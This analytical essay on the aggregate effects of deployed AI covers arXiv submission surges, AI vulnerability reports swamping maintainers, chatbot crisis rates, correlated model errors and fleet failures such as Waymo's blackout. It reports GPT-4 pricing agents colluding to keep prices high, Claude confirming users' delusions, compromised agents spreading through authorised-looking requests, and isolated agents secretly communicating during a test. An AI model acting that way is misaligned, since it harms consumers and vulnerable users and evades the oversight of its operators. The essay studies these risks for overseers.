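arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check what comes in. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its submissions as 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took eight years to double, then only two years to double again. At the earlier pace, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700 papers, so some 15,600 came on top of the old trend.

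AI tools explain some of the extra papers, but nobody has shown how many. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. Part of that growth probably comes from more people writing about AI, whether or not they used AI tools to write.

The September papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers, which is a usable estimate of the load. Boboris gives no figure for how many tickets the staff and moderators can handle, but it explains what used to keep the load down. One person could write only so many papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few who wrote far more. Any office, court or journal that has relied on the effort of applying to keep numbers manageable is also a good candidate for the list, because an agent can remove that effort.

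On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month while it improves its moderation tools. Submissions that month still rose 4.4 percent from September, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, not to all its authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different co-authors submit. Even if nobody does this, the limit only holds the total to twice the number of submitters, so 21,076 people submitting two each could account for all 42,152 papers. In terms of N × e, arXiv has limited e, the load from each submitter, but N can still grow. One month is too short to conclude that the limit failed, since October might have been busier without it.

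telescoper complains of "boilerplate papers" flooding the site. Avasthi replies that a scientist with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the cap holds back this work as well as the boilerplate. Both could be right, but neither gives a figure for the share of papers that are worthless. Moderators must spend time on both kinds, so even a large number of good papers would strain them.

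### Bug reports for software maintainers

Software has a similar queue of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Most known vulnerabilities get a record in a public catalogue called CVE, which gained 93,450 records in 2026 up to 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's CVE records, about 0.5 percent, to Anthropic. Someone who reviewed that project alone would therefore see very few of the year's records.

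The project also looks for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves an earlier version.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
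| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 12 percent of reported flaws, up from 6 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled. An overseer who tracked only the percentage would have thought the situation was improving. The reports also went to more projects, so the average number of unpatched reports per project rose only from about five to about seven. Some of the backlog exists because patches take a long time to write.

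VulnCheck's figures are bleaker, with 217 flaws fixed out of 37,966 found, and Poireault (2026) reported the 217 to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this number is so far below Anthropic's 629. The 217 are the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 is the better guide to how many flaws remain because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

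Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, who had been told about only 5,087 of them. Most of the others were still waiting to be checked by the outside security firms Anthropic relies on, which had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. It sent 3,225 of the reported flaws directly to maintainers without that independent check, which left the maintainers to do the checking.

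The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, noticed the strain early. VulnCheck reports that they rejected 19 of 34 published Anthropic reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. KIberblick could not check these figures because they rest on a LinkedIn post. The outside firms confirmed a much higher share, 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of all findings, and they count a bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

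More accurate agents won't necessarily reduce the load on maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says maintainers used to get mostly worthless reports from AI models and now get high-quality ones. A maintainer can close a worthless report after checking it, but a valid one also needs a patch, a test and a release. So e, the load per report, may rise as reports improve.

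The output here is probably more useful than harmful, because attackers could have found the same flaws. Of the 442 flaws, VulnCheck knows of only two that anyone has exploited. But Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw once its disclosure window closes, so attackers can read about it even if maintainers have fallen too far behind to patch it by then. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model.

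### Rare effects among hundreds of millions of users

Harm to users may add up without overloading any queue. If one user in a thousand suffers some harm, the number harmed is the total number of users divided by a thousand, so the figure to record is the rate of harm per user or per conversation.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of its chatbot's users who show signs of crisis in a given week. The company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had mental health clinicians review the guides, and searched real conversations for matches. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's chief executive as giving a total of 800 million weekly users, which can be used to convert these rates into numbers of people.

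| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures are also less certain than they look because, as OpenAI warns, even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. If 700 of a million users were true cases, it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The company would then report a rate of 0.16 percent when the true rate was 0.07 percent. OpenAI did not give its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct for these errors.

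For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked at both Claude's behavior and the user's state to find conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Severe reality distortion, for instance, means that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

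Severe reality-distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, about 1,140 in the sample. Roughly one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure assumed for illustration, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users each day. The number of people affected could be smaller, because one person can have many conversations. A pre-release test of 1,000 typical conversations would contain, on average, less than one case of severe distortion potential.

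A model assigned the ratings, and more than 95 percent of them fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since rating a "severe" case as "moderate" would still count as within one level. The rate for severe cases is therefore less certain than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018 percent. They think both figures are probably too low, because people often don't return to tell the chatbot what went wrong.

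The average rate also hides large differences between topics. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. If a million more programmers started using the system, the average would fall without anyone else being better off. An overseer should record the rate for each topic as well as the total.

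Users are unlikely to report this effect, since they gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to the average conversation. A company that tracked customer satisfaction would therefore see the effect as an improvement.

None of these rates shows that a chatbot caused a crisis. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use ChatGPT, and people in distress may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. The rate could be 0.07 percent whether ChatGPT harmed its users, helped them or made no difference. Suppose it made signs of psychosis or mania 10 percent more common among its users than they would otherwise have been. About 51,000 of the 560,000 people would then have those signs because of ChatGPT. The overseer couldn't learn this from the weekly rate alone, and would need to compare users with similar people who don't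 use the chatbot.

The Claude study comes closer to showing a cause, because it records Claude confirming a delusion. But it can't show what the user would have believed without that confirmation. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had sent feedback on. They don't attribute the increase to any particular model, since the mix of people who send feedback may have changed.

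Crisis care is also a shared resource, and referrals from AI systems could increase demand for it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people at risk to helplines. If 1 percent of the 1.2 million people who show signs of being suicidal called a helpline each week, helplines would receive 12,000 extra calls a week. Those calls might be exactly what the callers need, but helplines would need staff to answer them.

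### Slow erosion

Some writers worry that AI could erode society's ability to recover from disruptions, a loss that is much harder to count. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the *decisive* kind, one extremely capable system causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after an event that a healthier society would have survived.

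Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, insecure household devices give attackers access to networks, automation has eliminated many jobs, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate a response. Every part of the story affects the others, so a regulator who watched only one would miss the danger.

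In this account, the shared resource is society's capacity to absorb shocks. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor each sector and share their data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She responds to the objection that the effects are too complex to track by agreeing that they are complex but arguing that better monitoring would find the sensitive points. Her answer is reasonable but incomplete, because she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and an overseer would therefore have no figure to record for society's capacity.

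*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a triggering event or an AI system that seeks power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly because all three depend on them as workers, creators, voters and officials. As AI becomes a more competitive substitute in each role, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. Each replacement may make sense to whoever makes it, but, as with the Ithaca railway, nobody decides on the combined result.

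The best reason for doubt is that institutions notice problems and adapt. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and, with help from capable AI, respond much better than they could today. People would still own the capital that earns the income, and could tax any income that went to AI systems. On this view, it is much more likely that a small group of humans ends up with power than that all humans lose it.

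Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related complaint that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the protest, politics and conflict that would push back. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and expects society's ability to correct itself to weaken as disruptions accumulate. But her argument depends on that ability weakening faster than people respond, which she doesn't show.

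There is already evidence of adaptation. arXiv tightened its rules for review and position papers in computer science after receiving large numbers of AI-written ones, The Decoder reported, and the cap of October 2026 followed. curl changed its reporting rules, and OpenAI estimates that a model update cut inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. In all of these cases, though, someone had a queue to look at or had gone looking for the problem. Nobody has a record of citizens' influence over their governments comparable to arXiv's monthly totals, which go back to 1991, so the objection is weakest for the losses that worry Kulveit and colleagues most.

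Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that people can agree on what to do. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says that even if everyone had a loyal AI representative, those representatives might fail to solve problems that need collective action. For example, rival states with brilliant AI diplomats could still end up in an arms race. The co-author is unsure, and thinks it depends mainly on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together, which nobody has evidence on yet.

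An overseer can still put gradual disempowerment on the list by choosing something narrower to measure, such as the share of benefit decisions in which an official changed the AI system's draft. A falling share might mean the drafts had improved or officials had stopped reading them, so someone would need to check a sample by hand.

### An example entry

The entry below covers bug reports, where the public record is best. The daily rates are averages from 22 May to 2 November 2026. They cover Anthropic's whole project, because calculating the load per agent would require knowing how many agents were running.

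| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | Maintainers receive reports of flaws faster than they can fix them |
| Shared resource | Working hours of open-source maintainers |
| Load | About 21 reports a day to all projects together; hours per report unknown |
| Capacity | At least 3 patches a day across the same projects; upper limit unknown |
| Who would notice first | Maintainers of heavily scanned projects, such as curl |
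| Existing load | Reports from people and other companies' tools; each project would have to supply its own count |
| Measure to watch | Unpatched reports, by project, age and severity |
| Latest value | 4,458 in all on 2 November 2026, including an unknown number of duplicates and false alarms |
| Benefit | 629 flaws patched |
| What could mislead | A change in what counts as "fixed"; projects that stop accepting reports, which would shorten the queue without making the software safer |

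## Identifying effects of AI systems interacting or failing together

Multiplying the number of agents by their average load is a poor guide to their combined effect when agents fail at the same time or react to each other. Suppose a million agents each do one task a day and fail at one task in a thousand. They might produce about 1,000 failures every day, or none for most of a year and then 365,000 in one morning. The yearly failure rate is the same in both cases, but a support desk that could easily handle 1,000 failures a day could be overwhelmed by 365,000 at once.

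### How correlation changes the total

A *correlated failure* occurs when many systems fail at once because they share a component or meet the same event. Its effect on the total number of failures is easy to calculate. Suppose each of N agents fails with probability p, and count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The variance for one agent (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). If the agents fail independently, their variances add up to Np(1 − p).

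If they don't, each pair of agents contributes as well. Write ρ for the correlation between two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs adds 2ρp(1 − p), so the variance of the total number of failures is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance and measures how far the total typically is from its mean. The table uses a failure rate of 0.001.

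| Agents | Mean failures | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.001 is practically invisible in a trial of 100 agents. With a million agents, it makes the standard deviation of the total about thirty times larger than it would be if failures were independent, because the (N − 1)ρ in the brackets has grown to about 1,000. Adding still more agents would make independent failures more predictable relative to their mean, but here the standard deviation stays about as large as the mean.

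The formula gives the size of the swings but not their pattern. A million agents could produce no failures on half of all days and 2,000 on the other half, or about 990 on almost every day and 100,000 on one day in 10,000. Both patterns have a mean of about 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,000. An office could hire enough staff to handle 2,000 failures in a day. A day with 100,000 failures would come about once in 27 years, so a few years of records would probably contain no sign of it, and an estimate of ρ from those records would be close to zero. It's therefore safer to look directly for parts that the agents share than to wait for the data.

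### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using agents from several suppliers would reduce ρ if their models failed on different tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right because two good models often agree just by being right.

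On Helm, the average pair agreed on 60 percent of these questions, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42.3 percent and 12.7 percent. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

When two models both answered wrongly, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the maker. The paper's regression predicts that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Suppliers' products may therefore become more alike in their mistakes as they improve. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both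 got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that linked the two. An overseer who relied on suppliers' names would count them as independent models.

This measure shows whether two models that have both failed made the same mistake, while the ρ in the formula depends on whether they fail on the same tasks. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation that fits the formula, 0.679 between the errors of event-forecasting agents running the same model. N such agents are equivalent to N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent forecasters, so ten are equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten agents was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

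The correlation of 0.679 is not a suitable input to the formula for a million deployed agents, because all the agents in that test answered the same questions. Deployed agents mostly work on different tasks, so their correlation should be far lower on an ordinary day, but it could jump when they all receive the same unusual document.

Researchers also disagree about how much agreement between models is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any finding of excessive agreement depends on how often independent models would be expected to agree, and on which models and questions the researcher chose. If some questions are hard for every model, models will fail on them together without sharing a particular flaw. The cause of shared failures matters when choosing a remedy, because adding a second supplier doesn't help with questions that every supplier's model gets wrong.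 It matters less when preparing a response, since the support desk receives the same number of failures at once either way.

A common safeguard is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of them. When models failed on a question, on average 87 percent of those that failed chose the same wrong option. Shared mistakes probably don't fully explain the majority's lower score, since the vote also included weak models. But the result is a warning against treating agreement between models as confirmation.

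The same problem affects automated monitoring. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. An overseer who checks agents with a similar model could miss the most widespread errors.

Correlated judgments can also harm people even when no system breaks down. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because careful human recruiters at all 20 firms would also have turned down some poor candidates. But an applicant whom all the models misjudge gets no interview at any firm.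 Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants could gain on average from such a market, because those with several offers can choose the job they prefer.

### A fleet that shares one model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes how the worst outcomes change when many agents run on the same AI model. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, treat the harm from each agent as a combination of that agent's own bad luck and a shock that hits every agent because they share the AI model. As the number of agents grows, the individual bad luck averages out, but the shared shock does not.

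In one example, an agent's own bad luck causes 0.15 units of harm on average, and a shared shock that adds 1 unit per agent occurs in 3 percent of periods. The average harm per agent is therefore 0.18. The shock is present in three-fifths of the worst 5 percent of periods, so the average harm per agent in those periods is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, however many agents there are. Without the shock, even the worst periods of a very large fleet would average close to 0.15 per agent.

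Nagaraj and Lee also simulated a fleet that handles customer operations and calculated the reserve needed to cover losses in all but the worst 1 percent of cases. A single agent requires a reserve of $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the reserve falls to $153 per agent, but if the 256 share a model, it falls only to $782 per agent. The researchers state that the parameters are illustrative, so the fivefold gap is not an estimate for any real fleet.

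They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. For irreversible harm, this follows almost directly from their assumption that review never catches an irreversible action in time. The assumption is plausible for an instant bank transfer, but less convincing for an action that an operator could hold for an hour before it takes effect.

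### A shared help desk in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first send a request to a person who checks the scene remotely and confirms that it can go. The car waits for the reply.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above normal and replies slowed down. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes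 or more. Over 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The total counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases and that the cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes.

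Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had taken one minute of an assistant's time, the total would have been about 117 hours, which 70 assistants working on nothing else could have finished in less than two hours. They surely had other cars to help, and some were probably off shift, but the daily total was probably not the problem. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike", so an overseer should record the load in the busiest ten minutes as well as over the day.

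A company can easily have too few people on its help desk, because a small staff is enough when requests are independent. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1 percent of the time. On average ten need it at once, with a standard deviation of about three, so 20 assistants would nearly always be enough. After years of normal operation, 20 would seem ample, but if a blackout makes every car need help 10 percent of the time, about 100 will need it at once.

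The same blackout overloaded a second service staffed by people, Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers use it to report stalled cars, so it was overloaded when the most cars needed reporting. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the Waymo traffic jams looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor sorting of requests may have made the delays longer than the shortage of assistants alone would explain. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could waste time, since a blocked car can't move until the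 one in front of it does. Smith says this explanation is speculation, and Waymo has not published the records that would test it.

Asking a person at a dark signal is a cautious rule for one car. Waymo adopted it during its early deployment, and it worked in smaller outages. The company has since made several changes:

- A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert.
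- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.
- In a regional outage, Waymo can message the whole fleet so that cars need not ask at all, as a product director explains in Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

These changes mostly reduce the number of requests and do less to add people to answer them. That should help in the next blackout, but it also replaces many separate human checks with one instruction to the fleet, so an error in that instruction would affect every car at once. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how many cars it has per remote operator, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge in requests the company could handle.

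A different shared weakness appeared during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, when Waymo cars in San Francisco idled in gridlock until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). A fix for dark traffic signals would not keep the cars' batteries from running out, so an overseer should list everything the cars depend on and ask how a citywide event would affect each.

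Shared software can spread a fault to a whole fleet, but it also means that one correction can reach every vehicle. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### Prices that rise when both rivals automate

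Agents can also change each other's behaviour while each works as designed. Pricing is the best-studied case. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from the prices. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to rivals, and they counted a station as an adopter if several of these shifts happened close together.

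Adopters' profit margins rose by about 9 percent on average, but only at stations with a local competitor. The most telling comparison is among places with exactly two stations, where margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 percent when both did. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, those with no rivals should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

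Stations that expect higher margins might be more likely to buy the software. Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by using adoption across a station's brand, which depends more on headquarters than on the local market. The correction is reasonable but can't rule out that a brand changed something else at the same time. They also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both competing stations had adopted the software. This delay is consistent with software slowly adapting to its rival, and a three-month trial would have missed the increase.

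One station's result depended on what its rival used. Statisticians call it *interference* when one unit's treatment or behaviour affects the outcomes of other units. An overseer would have missed this effect by reviewing the software at a single station, or by comparing adopters with all other stations without accounting for their neighbours.

The German study can't show what happened inside the software. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) could look more closely in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* because they simulated the market. They gave each of two sellers an agent running GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In every round, each agent received past prices and its own earlier notes, then set its next price. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers added a reminder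 that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above that level. The agents' notes often referred to avoiding a price war.

Such a small wording change would look harmless in a review of either agent. It also gives the operator some control over the result and makes prices hard to predict from the model's name alone.

### Conventions and herding

Agents can settle on shared habits that none of them had at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a fixed list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. The groups settled on one name even though each agent had a record only of its own recent rounds and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

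Some groups also showed a bias that was absent in single agents. An agent with no history might choose two names about equally often, yet groups of such agents settled on one far more often. Small differences in how agents react to a success or failure with each name can build up over many rounds. A company could therefore test one agent for bias, find none and still release agents that are biased as a group. A minority that always used a different name could sometimes overturn a group's convention, and the size of minority needed varied a lot between models.

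Financial regulators worry about a related effect called herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy the crowd. Nagaraj and Lee report an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that gave language models a test previously used on finance professionals. The models herded less than the humans, following their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the humans. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, the models began to herd in some of the situations where herding was profitable.

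Nagaraj and Lee use a simple model to estimate how much such copying could increase harm. If each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, the fleet's average is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), so it doubles at λ = 0.5. Copying at a constant rate raises the average without causing sudden spikes. But if agents copy each other more in a crisis, harm can rise across the whole fleet at once, even if every agent runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture, since nobody has yet tested whether λ rises under stress.

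They also show how two channels that each look safe can together cause an outbreak. In one example, a compromised agent passes the problem to 0.8 others on average through technical links such as shared tools, which is too few for a lasting spread. It passes the problem to another 0.4 by sending them requests that look authorised. The total of 1.2 is enough for an outbreak to reach 31 percent of a large fleet. An auditor who checked only the technical links would have approved the fleet. Adding the two figures is valid only if an agent reached through a request can then spread the problem in both ways. If it can only send more requests, the outbreak dies out.

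### How far the laboratory results carry over

The pricing experiment had two sellers, stable demand and no newcomers who could undercut them. Real markets often have many sellers, and their customers shop around. Ashery's agents earned points for matching, while most deployed agents have no such reward. Both experiments also used models that are now old, and newer ones might collude or conform either more or less. The size of the effects in these experiments is therefore a poor forecast for any real market. Scenarios with no experiment behind them are even poorer forecasts, such as the one Darius and colleagues worked out on paper, in which trading agents in an electricity market collude without communicating.

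The finding that a group can behave differently from its members does carry over. The German petrol stations make this more credible because the effect there occurred in a real market. The stations' pricing software was not built on language models, so the two kinds of study support each other, but neither proves that today's agents raise prices. An overseer could narrow this gap in the evidence by running many copies of a new agent together in a realistic simulation of its market, then checking whether the same pattern appears in real prices after release.

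An overseer also can't assume that agents interact only where somebody planned for them to. In August 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had communicated with each other during a test.

### Groups that can do more than their members

Safety tests mostly measure what one agent can do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests could miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has that ability on its own.

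The argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies use cheaper, specialised agents with different tools and skills. Common communication standards let those agents find each other and pass on work, so a group can finish jobs that no member could finish alone. For a financial report, one agent might search for news, another extract figures from company filings and a third run the calculations, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. As more agents connect, the range of such jobs grows, either gradually or suddenly when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks. This growth might go unnoticed because there would be no single new system to test.

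Tomašev and colleagues support this with examples and analogies, such as companies and research institutes, not an experiment. They say their framework concerns future networks. The financial report also shows less than it seems to. Suppose the job has four steps, and each agent succeeds 90 percent of the time at its own step and 10 percent at the others. The group finishes the job 66 percent of the time, while any one agent working alone finishes it about once in 1,100 attempts. But a single agent with all four sets of tools might do as well as the group. In that case, the group's ability would come from the tools, and testing one agent with all of them would have revealed it.

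The forecasting and law results above also raise doubts about the argument. Ten copies of one model forecast no better than one agent, and a vote of 15 models did worse than the best of them. These results don't refute the idea, because pooling similar answers is different from dividing up a job, but they suggest that the number of agents matters less than how much their skills differ. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, but copies also share blind spots.

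One of the paper's premises quickly became outdated. The paper cites tests in which most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid improvement since then. As individual agents improve, they depend less on working in a group, but they also contribute more when they do.

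The missing evidence is a fair comparison between a group of agents and the best single agent, with both given the same tools, computing budget and time, and the test repeated as the group grows. The argument would be much stronger if the group kept solving types of problem that the single agent couldn't, and the gap widened with size. Tomašev and colleagues propose something close to this as a warning sign, along with tracking which agents keep working together.

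### Questions to ask about a deployment

An overseer can use the following questions to find out which of these mechanisms could affect a particular fleet. The operator will need to answer most of them, and several require a test.

- **What do the agents have in common?** The answer should cover the underlying model, tools, data sources, instructions and cloud provider. To check it, give agents from different suppliers the same unusual tasks and count how often they fail together. Many joint failures mean that buying from more suppliers would give little protection.
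- **What happens when an agent is unsure?** If it stops and asks a person, find out how many requests that service can answer in its busiest ten minutes, and what event could make a tenth of the fleet ask at once.
- **Which outside event would reach all of them on the same day?** A power cut, a changed government form or a faulty update might do so. A drill is better evidence than years of quiet records.
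- **Do the agents react to each other's output?** Change one agent's price or message in a trial and see whether the others change theirs. If they do, compare places where one party uses agents with places where everyone does, and continue for long enough to catch a slow effect.
- **Does a group of copies behave like one copy?** Run the same test on a single agent and on a few dozen in contact, and look for a bias or convention that only the group shows.
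- **Can a group do something dangerous that its best member can't?** Give the single agent all the group's tools before comparing them.
- **Who could stop the agents?** Reid and colleagues distinguish fleets under one organisation, fleets from several organisations that have agreed on rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. One organisation can pause its own fleet, much as a circuit breaker halts trading on a stock exchange. On the open internet, an operator can withdraw its own agents while everyone else's carry on.

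## Reviewing systems before deployment and what the review misses

An overseer has the most leverage over an operator before deployment, when it can still refuse permission. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites because they use radio, has reviewed megaconstellations at this stage for years. Its record is a good test of case-by-case review because the agency has ruled on applications for one satellite, for tens of thousands and for a million, and has explained its reasons in writing.

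### Rules written for one satellite

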